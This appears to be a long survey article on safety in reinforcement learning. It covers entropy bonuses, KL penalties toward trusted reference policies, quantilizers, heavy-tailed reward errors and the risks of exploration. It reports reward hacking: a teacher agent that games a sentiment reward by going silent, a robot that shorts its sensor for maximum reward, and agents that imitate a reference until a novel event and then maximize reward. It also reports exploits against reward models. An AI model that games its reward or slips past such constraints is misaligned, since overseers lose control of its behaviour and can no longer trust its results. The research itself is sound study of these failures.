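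Once alpha is above zero, no finite penalty makes an agent that samples from its policy completely safe. Massiani and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee in their Theorem 2. For any alpha above zero, any small probability delta and any small tolerance epsilon, there is a finite penalty above which the best policy is delta-safe, meaning that in every viable state it gives each unviable action a probability of at most delta. Its probabilities for viable actions are also within epsilon of those it would have if the unviable actions were unavailable. Delta applies to each action separately, so a state with ten unviable actions could have a total risk of ten times delta.

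The proof shows how large a penalty p is enough:

p > [ u1 − v1 + alpha × (u2 + ln(1/delta)) ] / u3

Here u1 is an upper bound on the task reward the agent can collect after an unviable action, and v1 is a lower bound on the soft value of a viable one. Alpha × u2 bounds the entropy bonus the agent can still collect after the unviable action, and u3 is the smallest discounted share of the penalty that such an action incurs. The required penalty grows linearly with alpha, and each tenfold reduction in delta adds 2.3 × alpha / u3 to it.

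If the designer applies the penalty only at the moment of failure, u3 can be very small. With gamma = 0.95 and 100 steps between the fatal action and the failure, the penalty has to be about 170 times larger than for an immediate failure. Massiani and colleagues suggest applying it sooner after the fatal action where possible, because very large penalties can make neural networks unstable.

Their second grid, a cliff without a fence, shows why a high enough alpha overcomes any fixed penalty. An agent that enters the cliff pays p once and stays there for good, but it still has four moves to choose from, none of which costs anything. Apart from the penalty, the cliff is therefore as good as the target. Stepping off is worth at most p less than the best alternative, and since the best of four actions has a probability of at least a quarter, the agent steps off with a probability of at least

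exp(−p/alpha) / 4

With p = 50, this minimum is negligible at alpha = 1, 0.17% at alpha = 10 and 9% at alpha = 50, and it approaches 25% as alpha grows further. By then the penalty barely affects the agent's choices and all four moves are acceptable on every square, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep away from the edge either. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) found a related trade-off in agents trained to explore as widely as possible within a safety limit. More entropy raised their violations towards the limit, and a larger penalty weight reduced violations with little loss of entropy.

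A policy's mode, its most probable action in each state, is much easier to make safe than its sampled actions. Above some finite penalty, the mode is viable in every viable state, so an agent that always takes it never fails. In a grid with four moves, the most probable move has a probability of at least 25%, so it is enough to keep delta, the probability of unviable moves, below 25%. A policy that steps off the cliff 20% of the time when sampled can therefore be safe when the agent always takes the most probable move.

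Theorem 2 assumes that a task has finitely many states and actions and that each action has a predictable effect. It describes the best policy for such a task, rather than the policy a neural network learns. Robotics meets none of these conditions, so the case for entropy there depends on experiments.

### The pendulum and the hopper

Massiani and colleagues trained SAC on two simulated robots at fixed values of alpha from 0.1 to 1.0, with 25 random starting points for each value. They trained the policies without outside disturbance, then ran the mode of each one for 100 episodes per setting with random noise added to every action.

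The first robot was a pendulum that started upright. If it tipped 90 degrees, it failed and lost 90 points. The reward was highest at a lean of 40 degrees, which the motor was too weak to hold, so the reward always encouraged the agent to lean too far. At low alpha the pendulum leaned close to the angle from which it could not recover, and at higher alpha it stood straighter. The second robot was the one-legged hopper, which was penalized for leaving a healthy upright posture (by 500 points in the description of the experiment, but 300 in the list of settings). The table shows how often each robot completed an episode without failing. Noise is given as the largest disturbance to an action, and the highest level for each robot equals the strongest action it can take.

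| Alpha | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, noise 1 | Pendulum, noise 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 | Hopper, noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

In the pendulum tests, all the policies look equally safe without noise, and only a disturbance shows that some of them were close to failure. The results also bear directly on the argument about modes, because the agents took no random actions of their own during the test. The difference came from the positions they had learned to hold when trained with the entropy bonus.

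The results for the hopper are less clear. At alpha = 1.0 it failed 11% of the time without noise, which is worse than at 0.8, and results varied widely between training runs. Returns fell as alpha rose for both robots. The hopper learned a slower, shorter gait, and in some runs at high alpha it learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying healthy. Massiani and colleagues call standing still arguably the most robust behaviour, and their table counts it as a success. Some of the hopper's apparent gain in safety therefore comes from standing still instead of moving forward.

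The experiments test only noise in the agent's own actions. An engineer who expected such noise could also train the agent with it, as SARSA trains with its own random moves, but the study does not compare the two approaches. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) removed future entropy from SAC's value estimates and kept the entropy term only in the policy update. Performance and robustness were comparable or better across many control tasks, even though this version of SAC has no direct incentive to seek out states with more options. It still learns the value of its own random behaviour, much as SARSA does, which may be enough to keep it away from edges.

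### Robustness of the return

The best-known theoretical argument that entropy makes agents robust concerns changes to the task, not rare catastrophic actions. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) consider an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then alters the rewards within a certain budget. The worst alteration reduces the reward most for the actions the agent takes most often, so an agent that spreads its choices loses less. Its worst-case return equals its ordinary return plus entropy, which is the quantity it was already maximizing.

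Eysenbach and Levine then extend the result to changes in how the world responds to actions. The entropy objective gives a lower bound on the worst-case return, and the adversary's budget is at least as large as the entropy the policy collects over an episode. A larger alpha thus protects against larger changes. The reward must be positive, and the agent has to train on a pessimistic version based on its logarithm, which heavily penalizes outcomes with almost no reward. They stress that the agent is not robust with respect to this pessimistic reward.

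In one test, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The agent trained without an entropy bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The agent trained with the bonus used many routes and often got past. In another test, where the task was to put a peg in a hole, the researchers moved the hole to the worst place they could find. When they moved it by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the agent trained with the bonus still succeeded.

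Massiani and colleagues distinguish their kind of robustness from that of Eysenbach and Levine, who ask whether the agent still earns a high return in a changed world. Massiani's group asks whether it still avoids failure. An agent that gets past a new obstacle on most tries is robust in terms of return, but that is not enough if a collision is catastrophic. The two kinds of robustness also arise differently. The puck gets past the obstacle because the agent samples from several routes, and much of that advantage would be lost if the agent always followed the mode of its policy, whereas the pendulum stays up because the mode itself keeps away from the edge.

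### When keeping away is the right choice

In the toy problem of Zhang and colleagues, the agent accepts a sure loss of 1 point to avoid a state where 90% of the actions lose 20 points. On the fenced cliff, the agent takes a longer route to avoid squares where one of the four moves is unavailable. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but one paper presents it as SAC being misled and the other as SAC being careful. The numbers in the toy problem show when each description would be right.

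The narrow state gives a reward of 1 for a hit, and an agent that misses with probability s has an expected reward of 1 − 21s. That is better than a sure −1 as long as s is below 2/21, or 9.5%. The policy SAC learned for the narrow state would miss only about once in 1,600 tries. If nothing else disturbed its actions, SAC could have chosen the narrow state and received almost the full point, so avoiding it was a mistake. But suppose the robot's motor adds noise of up to 0.11 in either direction. The safe window extends 0.1 either side of zero, so even an agent with perfect aim would miss about 9% of the time, and slightly more noise would make the sure loss the better choice.

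With an entropy bonus, the agent therefore gives up some reward to guard against slips, but the amount depends on alpha rather than on the actual risk. It will give up 2.3 × alpha to avoid a state whose safe range is a tenth as wide, whatever the chance of a slip and the harm it would do. If the penalty for a miss were 2,000 points instead of 20, the sure loss would be the better choice whenever the chance of a miss exceeded 0.1%. Yet the soft value of the narrow state would hardly change, because the policy already gives the bad actions almost no probability. At alpha = 0.2 the agent would enter the narrow state in either case. A bigger penalty makes an agent less likely to choose a fatal action, but beyond a certain point it does not make the agent keep a wider safety margin. Only a higher alpha does that, and it requires a higher penalty as well. This is a serious limitation where failures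 are catastrophic, since a designer would want the margin to grow with the harm.

The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on whether the agent can reach safe states that tolerate a wide range of actions. The pendulum can stand upright and the hopper can stand still, and both positions tolerate such a range. A quadrotor has to control its rotors precisely just to stay in the air. If every safe state allows only a narrow range of actions, the only states with a wide choice are those from which the agent will crash whatever it does. The entropy bonus counts all of the actions in those states, while the limit derived by Massiani and colleagues counts only viable ones. A sufficient penalty makes the two counts agree by deterring the agent from unviable actions. The vehicle and quadrotor tasks lacked such a penalty, so their results do not contradict those from the pendulum.

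Whether a failure ends the episode can matter as much as the penalty. If falling off the unfenced cliff ended the episode, the agent would also lose all its future entropy bonuses, and this loss grows with alpha. At the study's discount factor of 0.95, the probability of stepping off would then settle below one in a billion as alpha increased, instead of approaching 25%. Massiani and colleagues ended episodes at failure in the pendulum and hopper tests, and they note that this acts as an extra penalty that adjusts automatically to alpha. It does so only while the entropy is positive, and the six-motor robot's entropy was not.

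Even when an entropy bonus favours survival, it can interfere with learning the task. Yu and colleagues trained SAC to make a two-legged robot walk. A fall lost it 100 points and ended the episode. In one run the robot did the splits and stayed in place, collecting the entropy bonus until time ran out. Alpha, the weight on the bonus, later fell, but the agent took a long time to unlearn the behaviour.

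The two kinds of evidence support different ways of running the trained agent. The pendulum results and the guarantee that the mode is safe apply to an agent that always takes its most probable action. The puck results depend on sampling, and a sampled agent has only the delta-safe guarantee. Following the mode removes random slips, but it cannot correct a preference for the wrong state, as the toy problem showed. An engineer who wants the safety benefit of entropy therefore needs a penalty that grows with alpha during training, and should switch off the randomness afterwards. Switching it off is not an option if the agent's behaviour needs to vary.

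## The view that staying close to a trusted policy is the safeguard

The safety case for an entropy bonus depends on a penalty for failure, so the designer has to know in advance what counts as failure. A KL penalty can also protect against mistakes that nobody thought to describe. A careful driver avoids thousands of errors without listing them, and a reference policy that drives the same way gives each of those errors a low probability. Penalizing an agent for departing from the reference therefore discourages all of them, including any that the reward function does not penalize or even rewards.

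### How far the penalty lets a probability move

Written out with the factor Z that makes the probabilities sum to one, the best policy under a KL penalty is

π(a) = reference(a) × exp(r(a)/beta) / Z, with Z = Σ reference(b) exp(r(b)/beta)

Z is the average of exp(r/beta) over the actions the reference would take. Suppose every reward lies between r_min and r_min + R. Then exp(r(a)/beta) and Z both lie between exp(r_min/beta) and exp((r_min + R)/beta), so dividing one by the other gives a limit in each direction:

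exp(−R/beta) ≤ π(a)/reference(a) ≤ exp(R/beta)

With R = 1 and beta = 0.1, the factor exp(R/beta) is e^10, or about 22,000. An action the reference policy takes once in a billion choices can rise to a probability of at most about 2.2 in 100,000, even if a faulty reward function gives it the highest score. An action the reference policy never takes has probability zero under the new policy too.

The lower limit can preserve the reference policy's bad habits. Suppose the reference takes a harmful shortcut 10% of the time, and the reward is 0 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else. The best policy still takes the shortcut about once in 200,000 choices. Lowering beta lets training suppress bad habits further, but it also makes new ones easier to introduce. Halving beta would square the factor, to about 485 million, which would practically eliminate the shortcut but could raise the probability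 of the one-in-a-billion action to 33%.

For an agent that acts over many steps, R is the range of the total return. If the agent can earn up to 1 point at each of 100 steps, R = 100, and at beta = 0.1 the factor becomes e^1000, which is too large for the bound to be useful. The bound is most useful when the agent receives a single score at the end. This is common in current language-model training, where a program often just checks the final answer against the correct one, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes.

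The bound also applies only to the best policy, which training never quite reaches. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) shows that a policy's shortfall on the combined objective equals beta times its KL divergence from the best policy, summed over the steps. At beta = 0.1, a policy that falls short by 0.01, or 1% of the reward range, can therefore have a divergence of 0.1. That is enough to raise the probability of a dangerous action from 2.2 in 100,000 to 1.8%, about 800 times as high. In practice, training would rarely sample a one-in-a-billion action, so it would have little opportunity to raise that action's probability above the best policy's.

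Even an untrained policy can serve as a safe reference, because causing serious harm takes skill. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and stays down. If a disaster takes 50 correct choices in a row from ten options each, a random policy causes it with probability 10^−50, and multiplying that by 22,000 makes no practical difference. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that maximizes a fixed score for outcomes that only approximates what its designer wants. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the score contains a prohibitive amount of information about the designer's preferences.

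Marklund and colleagues then prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the score contains, some score and some strength of KL penalty give a better expected result than the best untrained policies, provided that some of those policies are better than others. The theorem guarantees that a good setting exists but gives no way to find it. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that constraining an agent this way limits its usefulness. A pretrained language model does not offer the same protection as an untrained policy, because it can already write working code and plausible plans.

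### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a simpler way to stay close to a trusted policy, called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by reward, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples from that fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the idea with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

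Each action that survives the cut has at most 1/q times its trusted probability. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ trusted(a) c(a)

If the trusted distribution causes a disaster once in a billion choices, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one at most once in ten million, even if the designer doesn't know what the disaster is. But the guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Ten steps at q = 10% can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by ten billion, so quantilizing whole plans is safer.

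Unlike a KL penalty, a quantilizer can remove a bad habit completely, because actions below its reward cutoff have probability zero. But if the reward function doesn't penalize the habit, it can become up to 1/q times as common. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* therefore assumes that teachers may forget some failures when writing the reward, but not their own common mistakes.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) apply the idea to faulty reward signals in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. A reward maximizer would stay in the shower. They show that a quantilizer may do better when states with high reward far outnumber corrupt ones. If 200 states show a high reward and only ten of them are corrupt, a state chosen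 at random from the 200 has a 5% chance of being corrupt. That is much better than certainty, but still far too high if the corrupt states are catastrophic.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare a quantilizer to someone picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. They raise several objections. Somebody has to supply the trusted distribution and estimate how often it goes wrong. Reducing q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

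### What a budget of ten nats allows

Instead of fixing beta, some engineers cap the KL divergence or adjust beta until the divergence reaches a target. They measure the divergence in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Even ten nats can allow a rare event to become routine.

Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million under the reference and p under the policy, which otherwise behaves like the reference. The divergence is

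p ln(p / 10^−6) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − 10^−6))

At p = 0.76, the first term is 0.76 × 13.54 = 10.29 and the second is 0.24 × (−1.43) = −0.34, for a total of 9.95. A budget of ten nats therefore allows the one-in-a-million event to happen about 76% of the time. A one-in-a-billion event can reach a probability of 52%. Making an event a thousand times rarer offers little extra protection because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the rarity.

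A quantilizer with q = 1/22,026 also diverges from its reference by at most ten nats, but it cannot raise the probability of the one-in-a-million event above 2.2%, because it limits the probability ratio for every action. The KL budget limits only the average log ratio.

Defenders of KL penalties can reply that the 76% is a worst case, in which the agent uses its whole budget on one event. If the reward has a range of 1 and beta stays at 0.1, the probability of that event cannot exceed 2.2%, which is a good reason to prefer a fixed penalty to a fixed budget. But a drop in beta to just 0.067 raises that limit to 75%. A controller that automatically adjusts beta to meet a KL target could make that change without anyone noticing.

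The divergence over an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so an agent can copy the reference policy almost all the time and save its divergence budget for one occasion. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise engineers to consider the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. A limit of 0.04 nats per token allows about ten nats over 256 tokens.

### When the reference is only an imitation

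Cohen and colleagues agree that a KL constraint would work well if the reference were a policy people could trust, but they object that the reference is usually a model trained to predict what trusted people do. Suppose a bank clerk never wires a customer's savings to a stranger, but a model of the clerk does so once in a thousand times. The divergence of the clerk from the model is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the standard that training uses. Yet an agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from the clerk. This can happen because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third without being close to each other.

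More data would make the model a better copy of the clerk in familiar situations, but the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns unfamiliar ones. It assumes an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the person it imitates and initially weights each program by 2^−length, which favors shorter programs. This method, known as Solomonoff induction, cannot run on a real computer, but theorists use it as a model of learning that rules out no computable hypothesis in advance.

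For any program that describes a careful person, a slightly longer program behaves identically until some event E happens and then maximizes reward. If E has never happened, the person's past behaviour can't be used to distinguish the two. If this change adds D bits to the program, the imitator gives the longer version at least 2^−D times the weight of the shorter one. The same is true for every hypothesis, so when E occurs, the imitator gives a weight of at least 2^−D to the possibility that the person will now maximize reward. An agent that maximizes reward after E therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most D × ln 2 nats, or about 0.7 nats per added bit.

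The size of the switch does not depend on how much the imitator has seen. More experience only makes it harder to find a simple event that has never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of training data. The agent could imitate the person until such an event occurs and then use its entire budget.

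The theorem does not prove that the budgets in use today are unsafe. Twenty nats is about 29 bits, or less than four characters of text, and a program that recognizes an event and searches for a reward-maximizing policy would be far longer in any ordinary programming language. The theorem also shows only that such a policy exists, and training might not find it. More importantly, it implies that collecting more data from trustworthy people hardly increases the safe budget.

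### The silent teacher

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a 256-token conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. The reference policy was also Mixtral.

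They first tried the usual fixed penalty but could not find a value that worked. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to stop it prevented the agent from learning at all. They then built a network that could not exceed a given KL budget for the conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and each empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Silence was unlikely at first under the reference model, Mixtral, but after a few empty turns Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more rewarded replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it managed this only partly. When Cohen and colleagues doubled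 the length of the conversation without changing the budget, silence was about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20.

They asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred each teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference v. 10 nats | 84.7% v. 15.3% | 71.0% v. 29.0% |
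| Reference v. 20 nats | 88.7% v. 11.3% | 96.0% v. 4.0% |
| 10 nats v. 20 nats | 82.3% v. 17.7% | 85.7% v. 14.3% |

With a KL budget of ten nats, an agent can make a behaviour certain only if the reference policy gives that behaviour a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so they infer that the agent was further from human behaviour than from the model's imitation of it.

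The experiment produced a rude teacher rather than a disaster, and the authors acknowledge that the systems were too weak to show the failure their theorem describes. Silence was a simple behaviour, but its simplicity did not come from maximizing reward, so the experiment did not test that part of the theory. The result also supports the defenders on one point, since the judge clearly preferred the agent with the smaller budget. The models are now old, and the experiment does not show how a much more capable agent would use the same budget.

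Replacing KL divergence with another measure would not necessarily help. Total variation distance measures how much probability a policy moves from some actions to others, but not how unlikely the new actions were under the reference policy. A limit of 0.01 lets an agent take an action 1% of the time even if the reference never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the agent's expected reward, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. If the reward is wrong, these may be the actions the limit should prevent.

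### Doubt and overconfidence in new situations

The theorem assumes an imitator that stays uncertain in new situations, but neural networks often become overconfident in them. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate demonstrations of robot tasks. The networks gave each action a Gaussian distribution. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the width of this distribution shrank almost to zero when it should have grown, so the networks were most confident where they had the least training data.

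A KL penalty then pulls the agent strongly towards actions that may be poor. For Gaussians, the penalty for a difference d between the two means is d² / (2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the reference. If σ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the penalty for a difference of 0.1 rises from 0.5 to 50 nats. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a reference that becomes less certain away from the demonstrations, and their agents learned walking and hand-manipulation tasks much better.

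However, a less certain reference also gives the agent more freedom to do what the demonstrator never would, which is the danger Cohen and colleagues describe. In a new situation, the KL penalty may hold the agent to a mistake if the reference is confident, or barely constrain the agent if the reference is uncertain.

Cohen and colleagues propose a third option, a pessimistic imitator that can ask for help. It keeps every hypothesis about the person that still has substantial weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. If three hypotheses assign the wire transfer probabilities of 0%, 1% and 5%, the imitator gives it 0%. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

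If the correct hypothesis is on the list, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within ten nats of the imitator is then within ten nats of the person, and an action the person would never take still has probability zero. The designer can make it as likely as desired that the correct hypothesis always stays on the list by keeping hypotheses with lower weights, but the agent then asks for help more often.

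The agent asks for help less often over time. An earlier result by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda shows that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step is finite. This still allows many requests. For example, if the probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

The proposal is still theoretical, because the exact imitator would require impossible amounts of computation and Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test. A group of separately trained networks might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the networks might all leave out the same hypothesis. The researchers also accept that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could prevent it from doing much better than humans.

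### When errors in the reward have no limit

Even with a perfect reference policy, the reward can still cause problems, because the two-sided bound assumes that rewards have a limited range. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards without this limit. They treat the reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and find that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a familiar example, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

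With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can achieve any average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference. It behaves like the reference nearly all the time and makes rewards above some very high level t a little more likely. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference. The policy can raise its average by at least 10 points by getting rewards above 1,000 in 1% of its answers, which requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. It can get the same increase with 0.0024 nats by getting rewards above 100,000 in 0.01% of its answers. If the reward instead exceeds t with probability e^−t, each of these strategies requires about 10 nats.

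The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Kwa and colleagues call the outcome "catastrophic" because the policy ends up no more useful than the reference despite its enormous reward, whether or not it causes a disaster. If the highest rewards come from a dangerous exploit, a KL penalty does little to stop the agent from using it occasionally.

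They also prove that if the error and the true utility are light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, then reducing beta towards zero raises the true utility without limit. Heavy tails are impossible if the reward has a fixed maximum and minimum, as when a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. But limiting the reward can create errors of its own. For example, an agent that trades stocks for a reward with a fixed range has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

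Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models from that period, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B. Both models' scores were roughly normally distributed, Pythia's on random text and Starling's on 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. Using the best string 1% of the time would have been an inefficient exploit, because it would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 and the KL divergence by over 13 nats.

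These tests are reassuring about two models, but they measured the reward rather than its error and covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. The assumption that errors are independent of true quality is a bigger problem. Kwa and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments, true quality fell as optimization increased, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. They suspect that the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked.

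*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a penalty for heavy-tailed rewards based on Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence. At order 2, this is ln Σ π(a)²/reference(a). Squaring the policy's probability greatly increases the penalty for making rare events more likely. The strategy with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats has a Rényi divergence of about 16 nats. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the average reward, provided that the tails are not too heavy. The table compares the highest probability a rare event can reach under three limits.

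| Limit on the policy | Event with reference probability of one in a million | Event with reference probability of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 10 nats | 76% | 52% |
| Rényi divergence (order 2) of 10 nats | 15% | 0.47% |
| No action more than 22,026 times as likely | 2.2% | 0.0022% |

Another approach is to correct the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. A KL penalty made the policy much better when it was trained with an ordinary reward model, but worse when it was trained with the pessimistic one. This suggests that much of the penalty's benefit comes from compensating for overestimated rewards. However, the comparison concerned the quality of answers, and a designer worried about rare catastrophes would still have to trust the pessimistic model on actions it had never seen.

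### What the training code penalizes

A language model can produce too many texts to compute the KL divergence exactly, so training programs estimate it from samples. Shah and colleagues examined two common estimators. Both use ρ, a token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. K1 is −log ρ, and K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ. Both give the correct divergence on average. But programmers can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss that training minimizes, and this choice changes what the model learns.

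Of the four combinations, only K1 in the reward pushes the model in the right direction on average. K1 in the loss has no effect on average. When Shah and colleagues trained two models with seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics problems, K1 in the loss often made training unstable, and K3 in the reward made it collapse. K1 in the reward trained stably and led to better results, including in subjects outside the training data.

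K3 in the loss also trained stably, and popular algorithms such as GRPO use it. But its average gradient at each token is −Σ reference(a) ∇ log π(a), which is the gradient of KL(reference || policy), not the intended KL(policy || reference). KL(reference || policy) penalizes the model for making the reference's usual choices less likely. This may help preserve variety in the model's answers, which the intended KL allows training to reduce, but it does little to prevent new behaviour.

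Suppose again that R = 1, beta = 0.1, and an action with a reference probability of one in a billion gets a reward of 1 while every other action gets 0. Under the intended penalty, the best policy takes this action about twice in 100,000 choices. With the order reversed in the penalty, the policy maximizes approximately p + 0.1 × ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of the action, so the best policy takes it 90% of the time.

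Training could reinforce the action only after the model had sampled it, which is unlikely if the action's probability is one in a billion but not if it is one in ten thousand. Shah and colleagues measured performance on mathematics and science questions, not how often the models did something rare and harmful, so the practical risk is unknown. An engineer who relies on a KL penalty for safety should still check which order the code implements.

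## Whether an agent can learn to avoid dangers it has never tried

A penalty for failure protects an agent only after the agent has learned which actions lead to failure. The formulas for the softmax policy use the true value of each action, but an agent in training has only estimates, and its estimate for an action it has never tried is a guess. Critics and defenders of entropy bonuses can therefore agree on the formulas but disagree about how an agent behaves while its estimates are still guesses.

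If the agent has never tried anything like a fatal action, even a penalty of a million points has no effect until the agent incurs it. In a simulator the agent can then start again and learn from the mistake, but it can't do so after going over a real cliff.

The entropy bonus for taking an action is −alpha × log π(a), which depends only on the action's probability and not on what the agent knows about it. An agent gets the same bonus for trying something completely unfamiliar as for repeating an equally improbable action that has proved harmless a million times. Defenders can point out that an agent that keeps its distance from known dangers will also avoid unknown ones nearby, such as a hidden crack close to a cliff edge. But this does not protect the agent from a danger in the middle of what looks like open ground, which is where an entropy bonus draws it.

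*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists softmax exploration among the classical methods that cannot guarantee safety, because they rely on random actions. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines safe exploration as requiring every policy during training, as well as the final one, to be safe. The guarantee that Massiani and colleagues proved covers only the best policy for a task, which an agent reaches at the end of training, if at all.

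### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a certain kind of thorough explorer is eventually destroyed or incapacitated. Their agent runs without resets and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of its policy at any moment is the expected discounted future reward, scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward forever.

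An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its value approaches the best value achievable from its current position. This is a weak requirement, because an agent in an inescapable pit counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there.

The theorem assumes that no sequence of actions in the real environment leads to a value approaching 1, an assumption called No Heaven. Under this assumption, for any event, the probability is one that it either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with much power to act in the real world could normally destroy itself too.

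The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent keeps returning to a cliff top but only ever jumps twice. Suppose also that a second environment is identical to the real one until the third jump, after which every reward is 1 forever. A computer could calculate this environment's probabilities too, so the agent must also become optimal there. But the agent never makes the third jump, so its experience and behavior are the same in both environments. In the second environment it keeps passing up a value of 1, while the No Heaven assumption keeps its own value below 1. Its shortfall therefore never vanishes, which contradicts the definition.

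The same reasoning rules out any other finite number of jumps, and it extends to plans of many steps. The agent must therefore jump infinitely often. If each jump has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is at most 0.7%, and its chance of surviving them all is zero.

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to jump to find out.

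The theorem does not apply to agents held to a weaker standard. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments, may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent begins with a 50% belief that this step will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once early on raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a try at step 100 fails, the chance that the second action will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent keeps taking the first action. It may miss the larger reward, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider its behaviour reasonable given their result.

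### What this means for an entropy bonus

The theorem does not prove that an agent trained with an entropy bonus will destroy itself. SAC does not satisfy the theorem's main condition. With a fixed alpha, it never becomes optimal for reward because it keeps taking worse actions to maintain entropy. Random exploration can also miss things that a thorough explorer would find. Cohen, Catt and Hutter note that an agent exploring with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about features of its environment that appear at ever longer intervals.

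A simpler argument leads to a similar conclusion. If the gaps between soft values stay bounded, an agent that samples from a softmax policy and faces a fatal option infinitely often will eventually take it. With four actions and gaps of at most 5, this could happen as rarely as once in 600 choices at alpha = 1, or once in 290 billion at alpha = 0.2, in which case the agent would probably wear out first.

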